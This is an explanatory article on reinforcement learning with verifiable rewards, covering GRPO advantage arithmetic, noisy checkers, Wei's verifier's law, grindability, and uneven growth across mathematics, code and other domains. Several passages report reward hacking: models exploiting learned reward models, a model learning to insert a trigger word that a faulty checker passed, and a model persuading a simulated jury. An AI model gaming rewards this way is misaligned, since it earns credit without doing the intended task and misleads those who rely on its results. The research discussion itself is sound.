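# Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards and uneven capability growth across domains

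## What is a verifiable reward, and how does a model learn from one?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a computer program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that comes with tests. The model makes many attempts at each task, the program marks them, and training raises the probability of the attempts that passed. Researchers disagree about how far the resulting skill extends. Some think progress will be fast where a program can do the marking and slow elsewhere, which would help human oversight because people could check the work that models do best. Others expect the skill to spread to work that no program can mark, such as legal strategy or policy advice, where mistakes are harder to catch. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Where and What to Reward* that it was still unclear how gains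 transfer between the two kinds of task, partly because comparisons tend to change the training questions and the scoring method at the same time.

### From predicting text to making attempts

A language model first learns to predict text. In pretraining, developers run it over huge amounts of web pages, code and scientific writing, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an openly documented family from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and this used most of the computing power that went into the model. Developers often follow pretraining with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples.

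Both of those stages give the model text to copy, whereas reinforcement learning gives it only a task and a score. The model writes its own attempt, something scores it, and an update changes the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Nobody has to write out a good solution, but someone must provide a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, so the source of the score is central to this subject.

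The older source of reward is human preference, used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same request, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model then gives each new response a single score for the whole response. It does not use a correct answer for comparison, so it can score responses to any kind of request the preference data cover, including poems and letters of apology, which have no correct answer.

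RLVR puts a rule in the reward model's place. In the notation of Yin and colleagues, slightly simplified, the reward for response y to question x is

r(x, y) = 1 if ans(y) ≡ a(x), and 0 otherwise.

Here ans(y) is the final answer that a program extracts from the response, and a(x) is the reference answer. The sign ≡ means that the two are equivalent but not necessarily identical, so 0.5 should pass when the reference answer is 1/2.

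The reward model's score is a matter of degree and estimates an opinion, while the rule gives one of two values and depends only on the match. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, the rule always gives the same answer the same score, almost instantly and at almost no cost, with no second model to run. Anyone diagnosing a training run can also work out exactly what the rule rewards. A learned reward model is only an approximation, and training tends to exploit its errors. This is one form of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the task's designer wanted. The guide also notes that the rule only works for tasks a program can check, which excludes most open-ended helpfulness.

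### Three checkers

The simplest checker compares a model's answer with an answer key. The Chinese company DeepSeek, whose *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) did much to spread the method, had its model put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a marked box so that a program could find it and compare it with the key. But a correct answer can be written in many forms, and a poor parser will mark some of them wrong. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, addressed this by rewriting the questions so that the answers were integers, which are easy to parse. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c, so an answer of (3 + √5)/2 became 10. The program checks only the final answer, so a response that reaches 10 through a faulty argument or a lucky guess earns the same reward of 1 as a sound derivation.

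For code, the usual checker is a set of unit tests, small programs that run the submitted code on chosen inputs and compare its output with the correct output. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list, and the tests expect 2 for [3, 1, 2] and 2.5 for [4, 1, 3, 2]. An attempt that sorts the list and returns one element from the middle passes the first test but fails the second, where it should have averaged the two middle elements. If the reward requires every test to pass, the attempt gets 0. The same faulty function would have earned 1 if the tests had included only lists with an odd number of elements, so the reward's accuracy depends on which inputs the tests cover.

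A proof assistant is the strictest of the three. It is a program, such as Lean, that checks a proof written in a formal language against a fixed set of logical rules. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the model would have to state in that language that the numbers are 2m and 2n for some whole numbers m and n, and that their sum is 2(m + n). If any step doesn't follow, the program rejects the proof and the reward is 0. Unlike an answer key, a proof assistant checks the argument as well as the conclusion. But if somebody has misstated the theorem in the formal language, a model can earn the full reward for proving the wrong thing.

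### One update, worked through

How much to change the parameters should depend on how the score of 1 or 0 compares with the model's usual performance on that question, not on the score alone. A pass carries little information when the model nearly always gets the question right, and much more when it nearly always gets it wrong.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm in RLHF, gets the comparison from yet another model, which learns to predict the expected reward. That model is usually about as large as the one in training, so it is expensive, and its job is hard when the only reward arrives at the end of a long response. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in an earlier paper on mathematics, does without it. The model attempts the same question several times, and the average of the group serves as the yardstick. Each attempt i receives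 an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If a model attempts one question eight times and passes twice, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. Each pass is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625)/8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation, its square root, is 0.433. Dividing each attempt's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, for a pass and −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58, for a failure. The total upward push from the two passes equals the total downward push from the six failures.

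The standard deviation of 0.433 comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by the size of the group, eight, which is the convention in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by seven instead gives 0.463 and smaller advantages, +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice, the size of the group and the variety of its rewards among the factors that affect the estimate. The size of the reward doesn't affect the advantages. *DAPO* scores a pass +1 and a failure −1, and two passes in eight still give advantages of +1.73 and −0.58.

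Every token in an attempt then receives that attempt's advantage. The update raises the probability of each token, given the tokens before it, in the two passing responses and lowers it in the six failing ones. This is crude, because a passing response may contain a pointless detour, which the update reinforces, and a failing one may contain nine good steps and one mistake. The method relies on averaging over many attempts to correct for this. A clipping rule limits each change. At the common setting of 0.2, if a token starts with a probability of 0.01, the update stops raising it once it reaches 0.012. Many versions also penalize the model for drifting too far from a frozen earlier copy of itself, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their output probabilities. DAPO drops that penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where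 it started.

The same arithmetic gives very different results as the number of passes changes:

| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none passed | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none failed |

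In the top and bottom rows, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. (In practice, programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The advantages are therefore zero, and apart from any KL penalty, the model learns nothing from these groups, although they took as much compute to generate as the others. In the rows next to these, the standard deviation is small, so the lone pass or lone failure gets a very large advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this bias towards very easy and very hard questions among the method's trade-offs.

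Many groups have uniform results, so the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a question once in a hundred tries will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time. *DAPO* also reports that the share of questions with perfect scores rose during training, which left fewer questions the model could learn from. Its method discards every group with uniform results and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Adding this step, as the last of DAPO's changes, raised the model's score from 42% to 50% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives how much sampling this requires. If the model solves a question with probability p, the expected number of attempts before the set contains both a pass and a failure is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, which is three when p is one half and about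 a hundred when p is 0.01.

RLVR therefore works on questions that the model can already solve some of the time. If the model never succeeds, even a reliable checker has nothing to reward. DeepSeek's model was pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek's researchers say this let it produce plausible solutions from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

### Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1

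Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in *Tülu 3*, but the idea is older. They described the method as a simplified form of earlier work in which models learned from their own correct solutions or from the results of running code. Others had already used the approach for mathematics alone, and the Tülu team made it the last stage of an open recipe for training a general assistant. They used about 30,000 prompts. Half came from two mathematics collections, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and half were instructions with a constraint that a program could test. The model received a reward of 10 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and the team trained it with PPO.

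The gains were modest. The model with 8 billion parameters improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, while the 70-billion version stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K. The average over all of the team's benchmarks rose by 0.4 points for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger. Two side experiments are relevant to the later dispute. Adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward made the results noisier and did not help. Loosening the KL penalty, which let the model move further from its starting point, usually lowered the average score across all benchmarks, so gains on the checked tasks could come with losses on others.

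DeepSeek published much stronger results two months later. For the experimental model R1-Zero, its researchers applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model without first training it to imitate worked examples. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer during training, and it began to go back over its own steps and try alternatives, though nobody had given it examples of doing so.

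R1-Zero's output was also hard to read, mixing English and Chinese within a single response. DeepSeek's researchers reported that its performance in writing and in answering general questions was limited, which they attributed to the narrow focus of its training. They therefore trained the released model, R1, in several stages that alternated fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning. For mathematics, code and logic, they used only rule-based rewards because they had seen reward hacking when they used reward models in large runs. They had no such rules for general requests, so they trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. Another DeepSeek model, rather than people, supplied the preferences, judging each pair four times. The researchers used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against it risked reward hacking.

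R1's scores at each training stage give early evidence about transfer, meaning improvement on kinds of task that were not in the training. The first round of reinforcement learning, which concentrated on reasoning, raised AIME accuracy from 59.0% to 74.0%. Its effect on two benchmarks of open-ended requests was small and mixed: AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and ArenaHard fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The final round, which added general requests and preference rewards, raised AIME only from 78.1% to 79.8%, but raised AlpacaEval 2.0 from 62.1 to 87.6 and ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3. At face value, this favours the view that gains are confined to the kinds of task being rewarded. However, the final round introduced new prompts along with the new reward, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. The reward model's training pairs also came from a judge prompted in ArenaHard's own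 format, so some of the jump may reflect a better fit to that style of judging.

*DeepSeek-R1* already outlines the claim that models improve fastest where their work can be checked. According to the paper, a dependable reward is hard to construct for a task such as writing. If a model assigns the reward instead of a fixed rule, the model being trained becomes more likely to exploit it as training continues. The paper calls scaling up pure reinforcement learning for such complex tasks "an open challenge". As a stopgap, the researchers had people write examples for the model to imitate and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. They reported a milder version of the problem in software engineering, where checks exist but take so long to run that the team did little large-scale training, and R1 improved little over its predecessor. They expected machines to surpass people at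 any task that a verifier can evaluate, however complex.

### The method in 2026

By 2026 reinforcement learning had grown from a finishing step into a main area of investment, although much of the evidence for this is indirect. In June 2025 *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025), an analysis for the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis, judged that laboratories were still spending little on it compared with pretraining. Seven months later *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) described the same laboratories as intent on scaling it up and credited it with major gains in capability. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the AI governance group Oxford AIGI, is much more sceptical about the economics but describes the same shift from ever larger pretraining to large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model.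 A head of product at Scale AI, which supplies training data to several leading developers, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from less than a quarter six months before. Scale sells practice environments for this training, so it has an interest in the trend, and its figure covers all reinforcement learning, not only the kind with verifiable rewards.

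Developers who publish their training recipes give firmer evidence. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers chose RLVR over RLHF because a program could unambiguously check the response to every prompt in their reinforcement learning data. They therefore didn't need a reward model, whose noise might have obscured the signal. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the developers used reinforcement learning to train five separate experts in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (including knowing when to abstain), then merged them into one model. In each case, a verifier scored the outcome of the model's actions. These areas extend well beyond competition mathematics and often lack an exact answer key, so developers may use rubrics (written lists of grading criteria) or other models as checkers.

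Reinforcement learning's share of compute doesn't measure its importance. It took 4.7 days of that model's 13.3 days of post-training, the work that follows pretraining and its extensions, and pretraining still made up most of the total. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a reason to expect the share to grow. In its experiments, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters to about 28% for one of 680 million. Those models are hundreds of times smaller than the K2-Horizon flagship, so extending the trend that far is guesswork. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, replied to the Oxford analysis in *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, which describes the data on how reinforcement learning scales as thin.

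## Why would cheap checking make a capability grow faster?

RLVR only works where something can check the model's attempts, and a developer can afford far more of it where the checks are cheap. Several researchers have concluded that AI will advance fastest on tasks whose results are easiest to verify. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, is the best-known statement of this claim.

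### Verifier's law and its conditions

Wei started from the observation that solving a problem and checking a solution can take very different amounts of work. A sudoku takes a long time to fill in and almost no time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some tasks are harder to check than to attempt: anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but it would take years to find out whether the diet did people any good. Under Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training an AI system to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He broke verifiability down into five conditions:

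- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Fast checking:** a check takes a few seconds.
- **Scalable checking:** many solutions can go through the check at once.
- **Low noise:** the verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- **Graded reward:** it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem, and not only to sort them into right and wrong.

Most benchmarks don't provide a graded reward, as Wei acknowledged, because they mark answers only right or wrong. A graded reward matters because it lets a model learn from problems it can't yet solve. Under GRPO with pass-or-fail marking, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Suppose that eight attempts at a programming task all fail, but seven of them pass three of the ten tests and one passes seven. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the best attempt receives an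 advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone success among eight would receive under pass-or-fail marking.

Wei also pointed out that people can make a task more verifiable by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem that would otherwise be hard to mark, and a good set of tests does the same for code. So a task's verifiability depends partly on how much effort people have put into building a checker for it, which makes it harder to treat verifiability as a fixed property that explains progress.

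Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument from the history of software in *Verifiability*. He suggested that the best way to predict in the 1980s which jobs computers would take over was to ask whether somebody could specify the work as a set of rules. With machine learning, the best question is whether somebody can verify the result, because a model can then practise. The practice environment has to be resettable, so the model can start again; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automatic process can score each one. Where these conditions fail, Karpathy expected developers to depend on weaker methods such as imitation, or on the hope that skills learned elsewhere would carry over.

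It is tempting to sum all this up by saying that models improve on questions with a right answer, but the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, explained why that is wrong. Whether a certain chemical reaction will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding it out means running an experiment in a laboratory. A poem that must obey a set of formal constraints has no single correct version, yet a program can easily tell whether a given poem obeys them. Toner concluded that the poem would suit this kind of training much better than the chemistry. (The check would cover only the constraints, of course, and a dreadful poem could pass.)

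According to Toner, the outlook depends on where else, beyond mathematics and coding, developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and on how much improvement in the automatically graded areas spills over into other work. Rapid progress requires wide automatic grading, strong spillover, or both. She guessed that automatic grading would reach some new areas but only a small part of what people want from AI, and that spillover would be strong enough for small, hand-made training sets to cover the rest.

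### Volume

Suppose a developer has $10,000 to spend on checking a model's attempts. That buys 10 million automatic checks at $0.001 each, or 200 expert reviews at $50 each. These prices are illustrative, but $50 is reasonable for an expert review. According to the research firm Sacra, experts who work through Mercor, which supplies AI laboratories with human-made training data, earn more than $85 an hour on average, so $50 pays for about 35 minutes of their time.

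Two hundred expert reviews cover only 12 questions at 16 attempts each. If the model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, 200 reviews will yield about two successes to reinforce, while 10 million automatic checks will yield about 100,000. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training. At these prices, checking them all automatically would cost about $5,300, while expert reviews would cost about $265 million and take some 1,500 years of full-time work. Toner observed that human graders' time limits training as well as their pay, and that harder tasks need more specialised graders. Automatic grading removes that limit, and computing power then determines how long training can continue.

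This comparison overstates the advantage of automatic checking because it leaves out the cost of generating the attempts. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, expected that models would soon write about 500,000 tokens per attempt at an advanced task. At $15 per million tokens, each attempt would cost $7.50, and a group of 64 would cost $480. With this cost included, $10,000 buys about 1,330 attempts with automatic checks or 174 with expert reviews, so the gap shrinks from 50,000-fold to less than eightfold. For a short mathematics solution of 2,000 tokens, an attempt costs three cents and the gap is still about 1,600-fold. The volume argument is therefore much stronger for short tasks than for long ones, although an expert would surely need more than 35 minutes to review half a million tokens, which would widen the gap for long tasks.

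Building the checker also costs money, so automatic checking is cheap only for a developer who will use the same checker many times. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI's newsletter, interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at the companies that sell them practice environments. Several said a training task, meaning the instructions plus the grader, usually costs $200 to $2,000. Erdil and colleagues, who sell such environments, assumed that a developer would use each task in five training runs. With 64 attempts per run, the price of the task adds about $0.60 to $6 to each attempt. That is still well below $50 but hundreds or thousands of times the cost of running the check.

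### Noise

A cheap check helps only if its verdicts mean something. Let p be the probability that an attempt is correct, f the probability that the checker passes a wrong attempt, and g the probability that it fails a correct one. An attempt can earn a reward of 1 by being correct and passing, which happens with probability p(1 − g), or by being wrong and passing anyway, which happens with probability (1 − p)f. The expected reward is the sum:

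p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − f − g).

The f at the front is reward the model gets whether or not it improves, and GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group's average. The remaining term is p multiplied by 1 − f − g. If p rises by ten percentage points under a perfect checker, the expected reward rises by ten points. With f = 30% and g = 20%, it rises by only five. When f + g reaches 1, it doesn't rise at all. For example, a checker that passes 60% of wrong answers and fails 40% of right ones passes 60% of both, so its verdicts carry no information about whether an answer is right.

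Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived an equivalent formula in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out what it implies for training under GRPO. When 1 − f − g is positive, wrong solutions die out and noise only slows this down. At zero the model drifts, and below zero it learns to produce wrong solutions. The team tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose, stalled or fell as predicted.

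The claim that noise only slows training is less certain. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and found that random errors also lowered final accuracy when training had a fixed budget or a KL penalty, as real training often does. In one study the loss ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. In another, a Qwen model trained with wrong rewards on 40% of its questions scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% with clean rewards, while a Llama model's performance collapsed with wrong rewards on 30%.

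On harder problems, wrong answers make up a larger share of the attempts that get rewarded. Suppose 1% of attempts are correct (p = 1%), and the checker passes every correct answer (g = 0) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 5%). Out of 10,000 attempts, all 100 correct ones pass, but so do 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only about 17% of the 595 rewarded attempts are correct. The table gives the same calculation for other checkers and success rates. The error rates for the rule and the model judge are those Gupta and Joshi report for one mathematics benchmark, and applying them unchanged at every level of difficulty is a simplification.

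| Checker | f | g | 1 − f − g | Share of rewarded attempts that are right, p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with an answer key | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Worked example | 5% | 0% | 0.95 | 17% | 69% | 95% |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 2.5% | 22% | 71% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1% | 10% | 50% |

The rule rejects a tenth of the correct attempts, but everything it rewards is right. The model judge gives about half the signal, and on the hardest problems almost everything it rewards is wrong. The signal also depends on the subject. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rules recognised between 86% and 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science, where there are more ways to phrase a right answer. Even if those rules never accepted a wrong answer, their signal in science would be little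 more than half as strong as in mathematics.

In the worked example, the model can learn even though five in six of its rewards go to wrong answers, because a correct attempt is still 20 times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one. If the checker's mistakes are random, the rewarded wrong answers have nothing in common, so their influence averages out over many attempts, while the correct ones keep pushing the model in the same direction. Cheap checks help because a developer can compensate for a weak signal by running more of them. If the signal is half as strong, detecting a given improvement equally well takes roughly four times as many attempts, which is affordable at $0.001 a check but not at $50.

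More checks don't help if the checker's mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose the 495 wrong attempts all passed by using the same trick, and the trick always works. Each use of the trick then earns the same reward as a real solution, and the trick starts out almost five times as common. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker passed any response containing the word "python". The model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when trained with a clean checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. From results like these, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the rate of errors matters less than whether the model can find an error and repeat it.

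Ordinary weak tests, with no planted trigger, can be harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the effect of lax test suites for code under a preregistered plan. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but accuracy on fresh problems stayed within the margin the researchers had set beforehand, and the share of bad passes didn't grow. This fits the formula, since the tests still favoured correct programs on the whole. A developer therefore can't infer much about the resulting model from the number of false passes alone.

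### Tasks that a model can't repeat

Wei's conditions cover how a finished answer is judged, but not whether the model can make enough attempts. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and history, argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that this matters just as much. He called a task "grindable" if a model can attempt it many times in parallel, each time from an identical starting point. Fixing a bug is grindable because a developer can give each of a thousand agents a copy of the same code. Patel proposed the idea partly to explain why models have been slow to learn to operate ordinary websites, even though the results are easy to check.

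His main examples are building a business, winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election. Counting the votes gives an election a clear and reliable result. But a campaign takes months or years, and nobody can rerun it with one speech changed to see what difference the speech made. In GRPO, a single campaign is a group of one, so the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing whether the candidate wins or loses. Other algorithms can learn from single attempts, but they still need many comparable attempts to work out which of the campaign's thousands of decisions mattered.

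Karpathy had already asked for environments that are resettable and efficient, so the amendment applies more to Wei's list than to his. Patel adds cases where anyone can check the outcome but nobody can repeat the attempt. A developer could try to make such tasks grindable by simulating them, for example with a language model playing the jury. That would bring back the noise problem, because the model being trained might learn to persuade the simulated jury without getting any better at persuading real ones.

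Patel argued that models need repetition because they learn very little from each attempt during training. If they learned as much from one lawsuit as a lawyer does, they wouldn't need a thousand copies of it. He described a possible remedy, on-policy self-distillation, which trains a model to make the predictions it would have made with a long working session in its context. This doesn't require checking the outcome, but the model must have drawn the right lessons during the session. Grindability may therefore matter less in future, though in mid-2026 Patel still considered learning from scarce experience an unsolved problem.

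### Theories that take decades to confirm

Some people expect AI to be unusually good at making scientific breakthroughs because experiments make science verifiable. Dwarkesh Patel replied, in an earlier essay that grew out of an interview with the writer and physicist Michael Nielsen, that checking a major theory can take decades or centuries and often gives the wrong answer in the meantime.

Ancient critics rejected the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun because it implied that the nearer stars should appear to shift position over the year, and they saw no shift. The shift (stellar parallax) is real, but so small that nobody measured it until 1838. When Copernicus revived the idea in 1543, his model was no simpler than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one and predicted the planets' positions less accurately, so it would have scored lower on a reward for predictive accuracy. It correctly implied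 that Venus has phases like the Moon's, which Galileo observed in 1610, but so did Tycho Brahe's rival system, in which the Sun circled the Earth and the other planets circled the Sun.

A training reward also could not simply favour sticking with a successful theory when an observation contradicts it. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, Le Verrier inferred that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he had said. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, so astronomers looked for another unknown planet, which they called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory, explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. Astronomers had no way to tell beforehand that the same reasoning would be right for Uranus but wrong for Mercury.

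Patel concluded that it is hard to build a training loop for large conceptual breakthroughs. The difficulty differs from that of elections, which end with a count, because scientists may disagree for a century about what the evidence shows. Astronomers abandoned Brahe's system long before anyone measured parallax, so they must have relied on some kind of judgement, but Patel doubts that anyone understands that judgement well enough to turn it into a reward.

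The argument covers only part of science, and much research consists of narrower problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions and keeps the ones that score best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. That problem meets all five of Wei's conditions, and he expected AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years. Together, the two positions suggest that AI could contribute a great deal to research while doing little to decide between the largest scientific theories.

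### How good is the evidence for the law?

Wei's law is better read as a rule of thumb about where training is practical than as a literal claim of proportionality. His essay gives no unit for verifiability and measures no slope, and nothing in the mechanism suggests a straight line. A model doesn't learn 50,000 times as much from ten million checks as from 200, since many of them fall on questions it always or never gets right. Wei's main evidence is that most popular benchmarks were easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But as he noted, a benchmark that is hard to verify is unlikely to become popular. The record therefore consists almost entirely of checkable tasks, and it can't show that AI progresses more slowly on tasks that are hard to verify.

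The same selection affects everyday impressions of progress. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, an article about Karpathy's views, describes the gains in checkable areas as larger and "especially measurable". Mathematics and code may seem further ahead than they are because improvement there is easy to see.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) casts some doubt on whether capability growth is uneven. In the study, experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of how well models did more than 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. The results showed broad, continuous improvement and little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. But the study's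 forecast concerns work of minimally sufficient quality, so it could miss models pulling ahead on some tasks well above that level. Karpathy claimed that models may surpass the best human experts on checkable tasks, which is compatible with steady improvement everywhere else.

Pretraining data may explain part of any uneven growth, since reinforcement learning has more successes to strengthen in subjects that pretraining covered well. Gupta and Joshi review evidence from experiments with meaningless rewards. In one, training a Qwen mathematics model on random rewards raised its score on a standard benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no signal, so the improvement must have come from something else. One explanation is that the training brought out habits the model already had. Another is that the model had seen the benchmark before,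 since it could reproduce the rest of a problem from the first 60% in more than half of cases. Llama and OLMo models trained the same way gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the result suggests that not every gain that follows RLVR is due to the checker.

Programs could check chess games perfectly long before language models existed, so checkability can't explain why GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. According to a summary of Karpathy's April 2026 talk, republished by MarketNews, the reason may be that the training data contained far more chess. The summary also gives a rough formula that revises his earlier thesis: a jump in capability depends on verifiability multiplied by training attention, data coverage and economic value. Nobody has fitted this formula to data, but it implies that a perfectly checkable task can still see little progress if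 the other factors are small.

Developers' choices about what to work on are one of those factors. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes Karpathy, in the same talk, describing users as "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing". Wilkins's *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT...* reports that in January 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing. With limited capacity, it had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. At least some of that model's gap between code and prose therefore came from a decision about priorities. Poems with formal constraints are a milder example. They are easy to check, but Toner noted that developers seemed to ignore them because hardly anyone needs them.

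Money influences many of these decisions. Toner put automatic grading first among the reasons for training on code, but she also listed the profitability of coding tools and the large number of programmers at AI companies. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs focus on what is valuable and quantifiable, and expected office work such as expense reports and customer records to grow quickly for both reasons. One interviewee thought that demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, even though they are among the easiest to check. The founder of an environment company said that mathematics tasks didn't transfer as well to other abilities.

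Commercial value can also make a task checkable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a task as ready for automation only when the cost of having a machine do it and the cost of having a person verify the work are both low. It adds that firms often pay to measure complicated work only when they expect to keep the profits. On this account, commercial value explains part of the link between checkability and progress, because profitable tasks attract investment in training as well as in checkers.

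These causes are hard to separate by comparing whole fields. Code differs from legal strategy in how easily a program can mark it, but also in how much of it is freely available to train on, how much customers pay for it and how well AI researchers understand it. Rad and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments with corrupted rewards by keeping the model and the programming tasks the same and changing only the accuracy of the verdicts. Their results are good evidence that a more accurate checker speeds up learning within one kind of task, but they don't show how much of the difference between fields is due to checking.

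## Which checkable skills have grown fastest, and which have lagged?

Models have improved fastest at mathematics and coding. They have improved more slowly at operating a computer through its screen, and in Stanford's 2026 AI Index the best model still misread analog clocks about half the time. A program can grade all four skills, so the existence of a checker can't be the main reason for the differences between them.

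### Mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, most of them private, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can compare with the model's. Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, and scores rose from about 5% to 100% in fourteen months:

| When | Model | Problem set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini (high) | original | about 5–6% |
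| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | original, 48 problems | 13% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | original, 48 problems | 38% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | corrected, 43 problems | 97.6% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | corrected, 43 problems | 100% |

All five models are OpenAI's. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a prediction market question, gives the launch-day record as 6.25%, while the Chinese outlet QbitAI puts it at about 5%. The next two scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. QbitAI reported Astra's 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the perfect score from a run that Epoch started on 29 September.

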